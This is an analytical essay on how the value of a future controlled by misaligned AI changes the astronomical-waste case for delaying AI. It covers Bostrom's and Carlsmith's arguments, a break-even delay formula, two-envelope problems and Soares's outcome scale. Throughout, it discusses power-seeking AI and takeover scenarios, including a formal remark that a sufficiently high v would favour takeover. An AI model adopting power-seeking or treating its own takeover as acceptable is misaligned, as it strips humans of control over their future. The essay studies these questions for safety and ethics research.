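# The value of futures controlled by misaligned AI, and what it does to the case for delaying AI

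## Astronomical waste and why AI takeover is an unusual catastrophe

Astronomical waste is the value lost when the universe's resources go unused, or are used later than they could have been. Stars burn whether or not anyone collects their energy, and a civilisation able to settle other solar systems could use that energy to support enormous numbers of people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in a 2003 paper. It has since become a common argument for developing dangerous technologies slowly, including advanced artificial intelligence (AI). If one mistake could forfeit the whole future, even a small reduction in the chance of that mistake would seem to be worth some years of delay.

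This reasoning applies less neatly to AI than to other dangers. An AI that took control from humanity might settle space itself, and what it built there might be worth anything from nothing to a great deal. The more it would be worth, the less value would be lost in a takeover, and the weaker the case for delaying AI.

### From speed to safety

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts by estimating how many lives could exist but do not. Bostrom considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, which he estimates has roughly 10¹³ stars. An advanced civilisation could build planet-sized computers around these stars, each star powering perhaps 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second or fewer, so a single star could run about 10²⁵ simulated human minds at once, and the supercluster about 10³⁸. If each mind lives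 for a century, every century of delay loses about 10³⁸ lives, which Bostrom converts to about 10²⁹ lives a second.

Bostrom gives a second count for readers who doubt that a simulated person is a person. It assumes that an average star could sustain 10¹⁰ biological humans, somewhat more than the Earth's present population. The supercluster could then hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would lose over 10¹³ (ten trillion) lives. The two counts differ by a factor of about 10¹⁶, but this does little to weaken Bostrom's argument, which only requires the number to be huge.

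Bostrom counts the lost lives as lost value because he assumes they would be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption, since people commonly think that most lives today are worthwhile, and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could surely provide at least minimally good conditions. This part of his argument does not require utilitarianism. Someone who cares about friendship, character or beauty will also count the waste as an enormous loss, provided that they do not value one person's good less because many others are happy, and do not discount the future merely for being later. Bostrom thinks that both conditions can be relaxed slightly without changing the result.

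Settling the supercluster one second sooner would add more lives than any charity could hope to save, so the argument so far seems to imply that a utilitarian should advance technology as fast as possible.

Bostrom then adds the chance that settlement never happens, which reverses the conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years. Human choices can shift the start of expansion by only years or perhaps decades, while a catastrophe would lose all of that time. He concludes that reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth "a delay of over 10 million years".

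The paper doesn't show how it reaches that figure, but the calculation is easy to reconstruct. Suppose the future lasts one billion years and produces value at a steady rate. A year's delay then loses one billionth of the total value, while an extra percentage point of risk loses one hundredth of it in expectation, equivalent to ten million years of delay. A longer future raises the figure further. By the same calculation, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than a millionth of a percentage point. Bostrom therefore advises that utilitarians can simplify "maximise expected utility" to "minimise existential risk".

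The calculation assumes that a pause postpones expansion and otherwise changes only the chance that expansion goes well. It also assumes that the bad outcome is close to a total loss, and AI makes this second assumption doubtful.

The phrase in Bostrom's 2003 title refers to what is lost through delay, but the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Astronomical waste* notes that later writers mostly use the phrase for what is lost when expansion fails or goes wrong. Both are losses of the same resources, and the argument weighs one against the other.

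### Whose welfare goes into the sum

Bostrom's main conclusion assumes total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of welfare, whoever has it and whenever they live. On this view, a happy person who might exist in a billion years counts for as much as one alive today.

Many people find that hard to accept and lean toward a person-affecting view, which judges outcomes by their effects on particular people, in practice those already alive. Bostrom calculates that, if nobody now living will survive to see space settled, sudden extinction would shorten some six billion lives (the population when he wrote) by perhaps 40 years on average. That is a terrible loss, but he puts it in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing extinction risk becomes one important cause among several.

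If some living people might survive long enough to benefit from the technology, for instance through a cure for ageing, then someone with a person-affecting view has a strong reason both to avoid catastrophe and to hurry, because people keep dying while the technology is being developed. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of such survival below about 1%.

More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026) quantified that second reason in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), and about 1,400 years if superintelligence reduced everyone's mortality to that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, doing so still raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means any x below about 97%.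 When he assumes that safety improves with time, waiting can be worthwhile, but the best delay is typically less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. Bostrom is examining one moral perspective, and he says in the paper's online discussion that he would not argue that it is the correct one.

So the two views disagree about delay even before we consider what a misaligned AI would do with the universe. They also disagree about whether that matters. A total utilitarian, whose view supports very long delays, has to ask how much new minds' lives would be worth after a takeover, because good lives would add to the total. The question largely doesn't matter on the person-affecting view, because those minds would do nothing to make up for the people who lost their lives or their future.

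### Misaligned AI and takeover

A misaligned (or "unaligned") AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers or users intended. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but the serious worry is that systems that can plan and understand how the world works might seek power. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argues that power is useful for almost any objective, so capable systems with the wrong objectives may try to get and keep it. For example, an AI that does not value money for its own sake may still want it, because money usually helps with other goals.

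An AI takeover is an outcome in which misaligned AIs hold lasting control over the future, whether or not humans survive. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three ways a takeover might disempower humans. In domination, AIs exercise illegitimate power over people. In incapacitation, AIs take away people's capacity to build decent lives, including their ability to find food and shelter. In disenfranchisement, humans lose their influence over the shape of civilisation.

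Disenfranchisement is what matters for the long-term future. People could live in comfort on Earth for millions of years while AIs decide what happens to every other star. They would be better off than if they had been killed, but they would have almost as little say over the supercluster. Bales mostly sets aside whether losing power is always bad, but remarks that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from the loss of democratic control.

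Bostrom's 2003 paper describes an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An AI is intelligent and comes from Earth, so if a machine can count as life, an AI takeover does not meet the first condition. It would then be an existential catastrophe only if it met the second, which depends on what the potential was and how much of it the AI would waste.

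The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith reports Ord's note that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to, so an AI takeover would not necessarily qualify. Carlsmith uses the term for an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths human civilisation could realistically take. This report does the same, so whether a takeover counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what the AIs would do afterwards.

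### A catastrophe with a successor

By comparison, an asteroid large enough to end all complex life on Earth would leave nobody from Earth to settle space, and the stars' energy would go unused, so Bostrom's calculation applies almost as he wrote it. A total utilitarian will think the asteroid worth stopping as long as they believe that a future with a civilisation in it is better than an empty one.

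After an AI takeover, unlike after an asteroid strike that wiped out humanity, there would still be someone to build a civilisation. An AI system that could take the world from humans could probably also leave the planet, and would often have a reason to, since matter and energy are useful for nearly any goal. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the AIs would probably "continue to build a growing AI-civilisation", so anyone who thinks takeover is bad in the long run has to hold that this civilisation would be worse than a human one. Critics of a pause also use this contrast between the asteroid and the AI to accuse its supporters of species preference.

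This belief is harder to defend than the one about the asteroid, because it compares two futures that nobody has seen. Forethought suspects that most readers will judge the AI civilisation to be worse. It does not say that they are mistaken, but it questions their consistency. Many people think it hopeless to predict whether the distant future would go better under American or Chinese dominance, so it is odd for them to be confident that it would go better under humans than under AIs.

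Even if an asteroid wiped out humanity, another civilisation might eventually settle our part of the universe. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, Forethought puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation at more than 50%. If none did, or if all life on Earth had died, it puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this region at around 50%. Taking both figures as 50%, the region stays empty in only a quarter of the cases where humans alone die out. Someone who thought the replacements exactly as good as humans would then value preventing that extinction at a quarter of what a simple reading of Bostrom suggests. These figures are one writer's guesses about events hundreds of millions of years away, too speculative to rely on. Still, the difference between an asteroid and an AI takeover seems to be one of degree, since a successor might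 eventually emerge after an asteroid, while an AI bent on expansion would be one immediately.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) reports that researchers still generally regard an AI takeover as an ethical catastrophe, because humans might lose control over their future, the capacity to lead flourishing lives, or their lives altogether. These are weighty reasons, but they concern losses to humans and matter most on a person-affecting view. They count for nearly nothing in Bostrom's calculation, where a delay of a thousandth of a second loses more potential lives than there are people alive today, even on his lower estimate, which counts only biological lives. A total utilitarian therefore cannot justify a very long pause by pointing to the deaths of present people, and has to argue from what would fill the supercluster after a takeover.

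### What Carlsmith conceded

Writers who worry about AI takeover have long seen this gap. Carlsmith divides the case for concern into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The first five run from the feasibility of sufficiently capable AI systems by 2070 to the permanent disempowerment of more or less all of humanity. He gives them 65%, 80%, 40%, 65% and 40%, which multiply to a little over 5%. He gives 95% to the sixth premise, that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which leaves the total at about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

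Carlsmith gives the sixth premise the highest probability but argues for it the least, and he says that he has not thought about it very much. He also says that optimism about the future misaligned AIs would try to create would undermine the premise, because human disempowerment would then come "at a much lower cost to the future", and perhaps even to the present.

Carlsmith sketches some routes to that optimism. One is that sufficiently intelligent minds might converge on similar goals, perhaps because those goals are objectively right and a clever enough mind would see this and act on it. He thinks this is a bad reason to expect convergence, since an AI built to lose at chess does not begin to see the rightness of winning as it gets smarter. He finds it harder to assess whether intelligent agents might converge on cooperation because it benefits them, though he doubts that AIs much stronger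 than humans would need to be nice to humans for that reason. He also briefly mentions that the AIs might be conscious by default, feel pleasure, get what they want in a way that counts morally, or share some human values after a partly successful alignment effort.

Carlsmith's objection to takeover does not depend on rejecting all of these. He allows that sharing power with AIs may turn out to be the right path for humanity, and denies that humans have a deep right to rule the systems they build. He wants to prevent AIs from forcing that path on people before anyone understands what is at stake. This is a good reason to value having more time, and it would apply even if the AIs turned out to be decent successors. However, a total utilitarian cannot work out from it how many years of delay would be justified.

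His 95% is his confidence that the loss would be drastic, not an estimate of how much value would be lost. A future could fall drastically short of what humans might have achieved and still hold a fair amount of value. Lowering the 95% to 50% would cut his original estimate from about 5% to under 3%. That matters for a forecast of existential catastrophe, but Bostrom's trade-off between risk and delay also depends on the size of the loss. If a takeover left half the future's value intact, reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point would justify about half as long a delay as it would if a takeover left nothing of value.

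## How the retained fraction enters the calculation

The retained fraction, v, helps show when the justified delay shrinks in proportion to the loss and when it doesn't. It is the expected value of a future under misaligned AI, on a scale where the expected value of aligned expansion is 1. Aligned expansion is the settlement of space by humans, or by AIs that pursue what humans want. An expected value is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If v is 0, a takeover leaves nothing of value, and if v is 0.9, it leaves nine tenths of the value of aligned expansion. v would be above 1 if misaligned AIs made better use of the stars than humans would, and negative if the future were worse than an empty universe.

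### The break-even delay

Suppose that developers could launch advanced AI today, with probability p of a takeover. The future is worth 1 if there is no takeover and v if there is, so its expected value is (1 − p) + pv, or

1 − p(1 − v).

Waiting t years lowers the probability of takeover by D. It also postpones expansion, and each year of postponement loses a share r of the future's total value. Whoever ends up settling space starts later, so the loss applies to aligned and misaligned futures alike. The expected value after the delay is

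(1 − rt) × [1 − (p − D)(1 − v)].

Delay is the better choice when this is larger than the expected value of launching today. Rearranging the inequality gives

t < D(1 − v) / (r[1 − (p − D)(1 − v)]).

The right-hand side is the break-even delay, the longest wait that a given cut in risk can justify. When takeover is unlikely, the square bracket is close to 1 and the break-even delay is roughly D(1 − v)/r. The numerator is the cut in risk multiplied by what a takeover would destroy, and the denominator is the loss from a year of delay.

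Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, makes nearly the same calculation for existential risk in general. His example is an intervention that raises the chance of survival from 80% to 81%, which multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, or 1.0125. He treats the catastrophe as worth nothing, and adds in a footnote that if a tenth of the value survived it, reducing the risk would be worth only 10% less. This is the factor (1 − v) with v = 0.1. Ord can leave it out because he thinks a tenth is about the most that could remain after anything that counts as an existential catastrophe. A takeover might leave much more, so this calculation needs the factor.

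Bostrom's figure of ten million years of delay for a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk implies an r of about one billionth. With D at 0.01 (one percentage point) and a small p, the limits are as follows.

| Retained fraction (v) | Share lost in a takeover (1 − v) | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 20 million years |
| 0 | 1 | 10 million years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 million years |
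| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 million years |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100,000 years |
| 0.999999 | 0.000001 | 10 years |
| 1 or more | 0 or less | none |

Someone who becomes convinced that misaligned AI would preserve 90% of the future's value should therefore accept a tenth of the delay they accepted before. For a total utilitarian, the acceptable delay for a one-percentage-point reduction in risk falls from ten million years to one million, so the case for delay is weaker but still holds. To reject a ten-year pause that lowers the risk by one percentage point, a total utilitarian would need the retained fraction, v, to be above 0.999999. If the pause lowered the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point, v would still have to exceed 0.9999.

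Nobody can estimate the value of an AI civilisation to one part in ten thousand. An estimate of v might come out above 1, but it would fall between 0.9999 and 1 only by coincidence. So if r is a billionth, what matters in practice is whether v is below 1.

A higher probability of takeover lengthens these break-even delays, because waiting then postpones a future that is worth less in expectation. With p at 50%, the delay is about 19.6 million years at v = 0 and 1.05 million at v = 0.9. Their ratio is nearly nineteen instead of ten, so v matters somewhat more to people who think takeover is likely.

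A negative v would require something like suffering on a vast scale. The further v falls below zero, the stronger the case for delay becomes, with no upper limit. If p is 20% and v is −4, launching today has an expected value of zero, because the 80% chance of a good future, worth 1, is offset by the 20% chance of a future worth −4. The break-even delay is then the whole billion years. If v is lower still, never launching would be better than launching today.

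If the retained fraction v is above 1, the conclusion reverses. Lowering the probability of takeover then reduces the expected value of the future, so a delay that makes AI safer loses value through both the lost time and the lower probability of takeover. Speed still matters very little compared with which outcome occurs. If v were 2, a total utilitarian should accept almost ten million years of delay to *raise* the probability of takeover by one percentage point.

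The break-even delay is an upper limit, and the best delay is usually shorter, because safety research will probably reduce the risk by less each year once researchers have solved the easier problems. Waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of takeover by more than about r/(1 − v). On Bostrom's figure, that threshold is a ten-millionth of a percentage point if v is 0, and a millionth if v is 0.9. A delay could also raise v if developers used the time to build AIs that would do something worthwhile even after escaping control. With a 20% chance of takeover, raising v from 0.5 to 0.55 adds as much expected value as lowering the chance of takeover by two percentage points.

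### What a year of delay costs

These delays are so long because r is tiny, and the size of r depends on how the future ends. Ord draws the future as a curve of value produced per year, so the area under it is the total value. A delay slides the curve to the right. If something outside human control sets the end date, such as the stars burning out, each year of delay adds a year at today's level and removes one at the final level. When the final level is far above today's and close to the long-run average, r is one divided by the length of the future in years. If the future lasted only a million years, which Ord gives as the typical lifespan of a species, r would be a millionth, and the break-even delay would fall to 10,000 years at v = 0 and 1,000 years at v = 0.9.

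The shape of the curve makes less difference. Ord suggests that the yearly value of a civilisation spreading through space might grow as the cube of time. Its last year would then be worth four average years, so r would be four times as large, and Bostrom's ten million years would become two and a half million.

If humanity destroys itself, for example with a technology invented at a certain stage of development, a delay may push back the end date along with everything else. Each year of waiting then loses nothing and adds a year at today's level, so r is slightly negative. In that case, any delay that reduces the risk of takeover is worthwhile as long as v is below 1.

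A lasting risk of extinction has a much larger effect. If humanity has a permanent 0.1% chance per year of dying out for reasons unrelated to AI takeover, each year of waiting brings a one-in-a-thousand chance that nobody will be left to expand. That makes r about 0.001, a million times Bostrom's figure. One percentage point of risk reduction then justifies a delay of up to about ten years at v = 0, five years at v = 0.5, one year at v = 0.9 and five weeks at v = 0.99. Governments might consider delays of these lengths, and which ones are justified depends on v. For example, a nine-year pause that reduces risk by one percentage point is worth accepting if a takeover would waste all of the future's value, but not if it would waste only a tenth.

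The simplest model in David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, which he takes from Ord, gives every century the same value and the same probability of extinction. The expected future is then worth four centuries like the present one if the risk is 20% per century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by some fraction is worth that fraction of one century, however high the risk was, because the survivors face the same risk in every later century. Thorstad concludes that people who think existential risk is high should, other things being equal, place less value on reducing it.

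Faster growth in the value of future centuries makes reducing risk worth more, but it does not lower r. When Thorstad lets the value of each century grow as the cube of time, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth becomes worth about 60 present centuries, compared with a tenth of a century in the simplest model. But a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing the future reduces its expected value by a thousandth, however large that value is.

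A common reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan. It holds that risk is high now but will fall sharply if humanity survives the next few centuries. The value of reducing risk now depends heavily on how long the perilous period lasts. Suppose the risk is 20% per century during that period and 0.1% per century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries if the period lasts two centuries, but only a tenth of a century if it lasts fifty centuries.

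Thorstad finds the usual arguments for a short perilous period weak. The argument that humanity will grow wiser lacks detail. A model in which richer societies spend more on safety assumes that consumption creates the danger, but most of the feared risks come from technology. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids but do little in the near term against an engineered pandemic that travellers could carry. He leaves aside the possibility that AI would end the period, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the risks.

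That possibility matters because how much is lost by delaying AI depends on what would end the danger. If the danger will end on a certain date whether or not AI has arrived, waiting for AI adds no risk, and r falls back towards a billionth. If only advanced AI would end it, each year without AI adds a year of danger, and r is 0.001 even though the future afterwards might last a billion years. Someone can therefore accept all of Bostrom's claims about the size of the future and still conclude that a delay of more than a few years isn't worth it.

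An r of 0.1% a year comes to almost 10% a century, and it must exclude AI takeover, which p already covers. Thorstad reports Ord's estimates for the next century as one in ten thousand for all natural risks and one in a thousand for climate change. Spread over a hundred years, these imply an r of about one in a million and one in a hundred thousand, respectively. Even the larger r would allow a delay of 1,000 years at v = 0 and 100 years at v = 0.9. To reach 0.1%, one must believe that some other danger, most plausibly engineered pandemics, is very high and that waiting prolongs it.

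Valuing later lives less simply because they are later would have a similar effect. At a discount rate of 2% a year, one percentage point of risk reduction is worth half a year's delay even if v is 0. Economists often use rates of this size for money, but Ord rejects discounting welfare itself, as most moral philosophers do. He also cites experiments in which people were roughly indifferent to when someone else would receive a benefit.

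### Why averaging ratios misleads

So far v has been a known number, but in practice people have several guesses about it, and averaging them can give contradictory results. Suppose someone thinks the AI future is equally likely to be worth a tenth as much as the human one or ten times as much. If the human future's value is set to 1, the AI future is worth either 0.1 or 10, which averages 5.05, so the AI future looks about five times as good. If the AI future's value is set to 1 instead, the human future is worth either 10 or 0.1, which also averages 5.05, so the human future looks about five times as good.

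This is a version of the two-envelope paradox. One envelope contains twice as much money as another, and you pick one at random. The other envelope seems equally likely to hold double your amount or half of it, which averages to 1.25 times what you have, so it seems you should swap. But the same reasoning would then have you swap back. *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox* (Ackermans, 2025) shows that in one version of the argument, the average of 1.25 is correct but is the wrong basis for choosing. It is measured in units of the amount in your own envelope, which changes from case to case. If the envelopes hold $50 and $100, swapping either gains $50 or loses $50. The gain is 100% of your amount and the loss is 50% only because you start with $50 in one case and $100 in the other. The relevant quantity is the average amount in one envelope divided by the average amount in the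 other.

The retained fraction is also one expected value divided by another, and it can't be calculated just from knowing that the ratio is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10. The three rows below all have those ratios, with values in arbitrary units.

| What is uncertain | If the AI future is worse | If the AI future is better | Average human and AI values | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI future | Human 100, AI 10 | Human 100, AI 1,000 | 100 and 505 | 5.05 |
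| Only the human future | Human 1,000, AI 100 | Human 10, AI 100 | 505 and 100 | About 0.2 |
| Both, in mirror image | Human 100, AI 10 | Human 10, AI 100 | 55 and 55 | 1 |

At Bostrom's r, one percentage point of risk reduction would justify a delay of about eight million years in the second row and no delay in the others. Averaging the ratios works in the first row because the human future is worth the same in both cases. Ackermans proves more generally that comparing average ratios gives the right choice if each ratio is constant within each case and the quantity used as the unit has the same expected value in every case. A human future is a poor unit by this test because its value is so uncertain.

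The values of the two futures may also be correlated. Suppose there is a 50% chance that digital minds can be conscious. If they can, the human future is worth 1,000 and the AI future 500. If they cannot, the values are 1 and 0. The ratios are 0.5 and 0, which average to 0.25, but v is 500/1,001, or almost 0.5, because the case with more at stake gets more weight.

All of this assumes a common scale of value. There can be one when the uncertainty is factual, because a person who knows what they value can still be unsure how much of it a future would contain. A common scale is harder to establish when the disagreement is moral. In Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, Brian Tomasik imagines a man who has a mostly happy life, then suffers from cancer for several months before dying. A traditional utilitarian gives the happiness +10 and the suffering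 −1. Someone who gives more weight to suffering thinks it outweighs the happiness ten to one, and could write this as +10 and −100 or as +0.1 and −1. Either pair implies the same choices for that person, but if the two moral views are equally likely to be right, the life averages −40.5 with the first pair and +4.05 with the second.

The same could happen to a future with a great deal of happiness and some terrible suffering, so the sign of v, averaged across moral views, can depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Tomasik would rather treat the views as factions in a parliament, which bargain and divide resources between them. A charity budget is easier to divide this way than a single decision about when to launch AI. *The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights* agrees that some forms of averaging are inappropriate, but denies that the objection defeats the Moral Weights Project,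 which estimates how much the welfare of different animals counts. Averaging across moral views is therefore sometimes defensible, but anyone who offers a single figure for v has to explain what makes the units comparable. Otherwise it is safer to calculate the break-even delay separately under each view.

### When nobody knows which future is better

Someone might put both futures on one scale and still be unable to tell whether v is above or below 1. With r at a billionth, this uncertainty matters more than anything else in the calculation. A one-point reduction in risk justifies a delay of 100,000 years if v is 0.99, and none if v is 1.01. Setting v to exactly 1 favours launching immediately if delay loses any value at all, so it is less neutral than it may seem. It also requires the possibilities above and below 1 to cancel exactly. If v is 0.99999, the same reduction in risk justifies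 a delay of a century.

A better reason to wait is that people might find out what v is. Suppose v is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. Launching today then has an expected value of 1, whatever the probability of takeover. If people instead delay, learn which value is correct, and can reliably bring about the better future, they get 1 when v is 0.5 and 1.5 when v is 1.5, an average of 1.25. That would justify waiting up to 200 million years at Bostrom's r, or about 200 years if r is 0.001. If the delay had only a 1% chance of revealing v, the limits would be about 2.5 million years and 2.5 years.

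Carlsmith argued for having more time but didn't say how many years, and this calculation gives a number. The number probably overstates how much delay is justified, because the calculation assumes that people would recognise the right answer and act on it even if that meant giving up control. Some of the uncertainty is also moral, and more time may not resolve it. One consideration in favour of delay is that a pause can be ended at any time, whereas a takeover is permanent.

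Ord (2024) faces a similar problem in *On the value of advancing progress*. Whether advancing progress is good or bad depends on whether it also brings forward humanity's end, and he thinks we know very little about that. He recommends either learning more about this connection or trying to change which kinds of progress happen, rather than how soon progress happens overall. For AI, that would mean studying what misaligned systems would do with the future and working to make both possible futures better.

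A total utilitarian who expects never to learn the answer cannot use the size of the future as a guide. The effects on people alive today, which are negligible in Bostrom's sum, may then be the largest ones they can judge to be good or bad.

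## Why an AI with other goals might create almost nothing of value

The best-known reason for putting v close to 0 is that achieving most of the goals an AI might end up with wouldn't require happiness, friendship or anything else people care about. The argument rests on four claims. First, an AI can be extremely intelligent and still pursue almost any goal. Second, what humans value has many parts. Third, a future optimised for a goal that lacks some of those parts loses most of its value, even if it keeps the others. Fourth, the methods developers use to train AI don't reliably instil every part. If all four are true, misaligned AIs could settle every star within reach and leave the universe worth little more than an empty one.

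### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at working out how to achieve a goal, whatever the goal is. There may be a few exceptions, since a very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a very complicated goal.

The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an AI that always takes whichever action leads to the most paperclips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who did much to popularise it, imagines developers training an AI for some ordinary purpose, such as obeying orders safely. The AI ends up with a goal that nobody chose, left over from whatever signal the training happened to reward. The most efficient way to satisfy that goal might be to fill space with copies of some tiny molecular structure, perhaps one shaped like a paperclip.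 Yudkowsky says that treating the example as a story about a badly programmed factory distorts the original.

The orthogonality thesis is about which goals are possible, not which are likely. It is meant to counter the hope that any mind clever enough to take over the world would also be wise enough to use it well. Carlsmith rejects the same hope with his example of an AI built to lose at chess. Yudkowsky adds that an AI could only recognise its goal as a mistake by applying some standard, and the paperclip maximiser's only standard is the number of paperclips.

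Even if a clever AI discovered objective moral truths, it would act on them only if the discovery overrode whatever training had instilled. That seems a lot to assume, since humans often do things they know are wrong.

### Losing one part of what people value

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) claims that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals shaping it are inherited, reliably and in detail, from human morals and the standards people use to revise them. Yudkowsky says he would welcome a galaxy full of beings whose pleasures and life stories he could never understand. He expects that kind of future if things go right, but a dull one if the inheritance fails.

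Yudkowsky supports this with three imagined minds, each with almost all human values. One lacks boredom, so it replays one excellent experience forever. Another wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without having done either. The third doesn't care about experience, so it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. He admits that he doesn't know whether this third mind is possible, because consciousness still somewhat confuses him.

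Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission would be this damaging, not that every omission would. If a future's value were the sum of ten equal parts, losing one would leave nine tenths of the value. But if the parts multiply, so that each has value only when the others are present, losing one would leave nothing. His examples are meant to persuade the reader that at least some of the parts multiply.

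Total utilitarians would judge these three futures differently, because they disagree about what makes a life go well. A utilitarian who thinks that welfare is only pleasure has no objection to repetition. On this view, a universe filled with the most pleasant possible experience is close to ideal, and so is a universe of minds enjoying imaginary discoveries. Only the future without experience would be worthless. Critics of the paperclip maximiser have often noticed how much it resembles this kind of utilitarian, since both would fill the universe with copies of one optimised pattern. Someone who thinks that a good life also needs variety, achievement or contact with reality will find all three futures poor.

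So for a total utilitarian, how fragile value is depends on what they count as valuable. If only pleasure counts, v depends almost entirely on whether the AIs, or the minds they create, have pleasant experiences. On richer views, v can fall to nearly 0 in more ways.

Boredom may also be a poor choice of example. Several readers of Yudkowsky's essays have objected that an agent stuck doing the same thing never finds better methods, so almost any AI that has to do science and build spaceships will seek out new things. One suggested that a paperclip maximiser, with so much computing power and so many hard problems to solve, would have a more interesting life than any that people have written books about. *In Praise of Boredom*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, anticipates this objection. Humans want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, just as they enjoy sex even when they use birth control,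 but an ideal agent can explore without that desire. It would look for alternatives only while looking was worthwhile, then keep repeating the best option it had found.

Yudkowsky's reply seems right about the long run. The search might be fascinating, but only as a by-product, and that interest would fade once further searching stopped helping the AI achieve its goals. Over a billion years, most of the future could come after that point.

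The fragility of value is a reason to expect good things to be missing from a future controlled by an AI with other goals, but it doesn't rule out things that people strongly want to avoid. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) expects an AI that seized control of Earth to colonise the galaxy and do very interesting science and engineering, but warns that it would not necessarily care about preventing the suffering of weaker creatures. An AI indifferent to suffering could cause a great deal of it if suffering minds were useful to it, and v could then be negative.

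### Soares and Bensinger's scale

In 2022 Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, published an essay that graded these possibilities on a scale and gave them rough probabilities. Bensinger devised much of the scale, and Soares supplied the probabilities. The scale grades what happens to all the space that Earth's civilisation could reach before cosmic expansion or the borders of a powerful alien civilisation stopped it.

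The table lists Soares's probability for each grade in a world where humans somehow never build superintelligence or greatly enhance their own minds. The percentages are rounded conversions of the odds he gave.

| Grade | What it means | If nobody displaces humans | Allowing for aliens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 14% | 3% |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as space filled with glorious human civilisations, where people fulfil their potential and far fewer bad things happen for no reason | 68% | 15% |
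| Pretty good | Worse than that, but at least as good as space filled with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 3% | 21% |
| Conscious meh | Worse than that, but no worse than empty space, with a lot of conscious experience | 7% | 15% |
| Unconscious meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience | 7% | 42% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than empty space | 1% | 3% |
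| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physics allows | Under 0.5% | Under 0.5% |

Soares thinks humans without superintelligence would eventually lose their territory to somebody who had it. In the last column, he gives humans a 20% chance of keeping control, evolved aliens a 50% chance of taking it, and misaligned AIs built by aliens the remaining 30%. He gives the two utopias a combined 18%, and about 16 of those 18 percentage points come from the cases in which humans keep control. He evidently expects aliens and misaligned AIs to produce a utopia very rarely.

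Soares is much more hopeful about aliens than about misaligned AI, however. He guesses that most alien civilisations would be strange but worthwhile, and that an average one would be much better than empty space, because evolution would have shaped their values by a process similar to the one that shaped ours. Natural selection would have favoured ancestors who left descendants, their genes could have held only limited information, and they probably would have had to live in societies. AI developers instead select for skill at tasks that seem to require intelligence, and Soares thinks the goals this produces are less likely to overlap with human ones.

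He expects that, by default, misaligned AI will kill everyone and turn the reachable universe into a wasteland of "molecular squiggles", his preferred name for the paperclips. This is his example of the "unconscious meh" grade. He is about 90% confident that if people produced hundreds of random, unrelated superintelligent AIs, fewer than 1% of them would be conscious.

He ranks aligned superintelligence first, then humans without superintelligence, then a random alien species, then a random misaligned AI. He has a vague intuition that value drops by a big factor at each step. If every drop were a factor of ten, v would be 0.001, and the break-even delays would be almost the same as if a takeover left nothing of value.

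Soares calls these numbers off-the-cuff and unstable, and they are best read as a record of what one well-informed pessimist believes. His conclusion depends heavily on the figure for consciousness, which he bases on the view that human consciousness is an accident of our evolutionary history. He gives only some of his reasons for that view. He also thinks it more likely than not that few advanced alien species are sentient, yet finds it plausible that people would, on reflection, value unconscious aliens for their history and culture. Yudkowsky, by contrast, wrote that a universe with no one to witness it "might as well not be". If people would value such aliens, an unconscious AI civilisation might be worth something too, provided that it did more than make squiggles.

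The essay also defines misaligned AI broadly, as any AI that permanently takes control and does something other than exactly what people would ideally want. Bensinger said in discussion that the result might be fairly similar to what they wanted. To put v near 0 under that definition, one has to think that such near misses are either rare or almost as bad as complete failures.

### Wanting others to get what they want

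A common objection to aligning AI with human values is that these values are parochial, and that a broad-minded person should be glad for other minds to pursue their own goals. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), Soares accepts this broad-minded ideal but denies that AIs will automatically share it.

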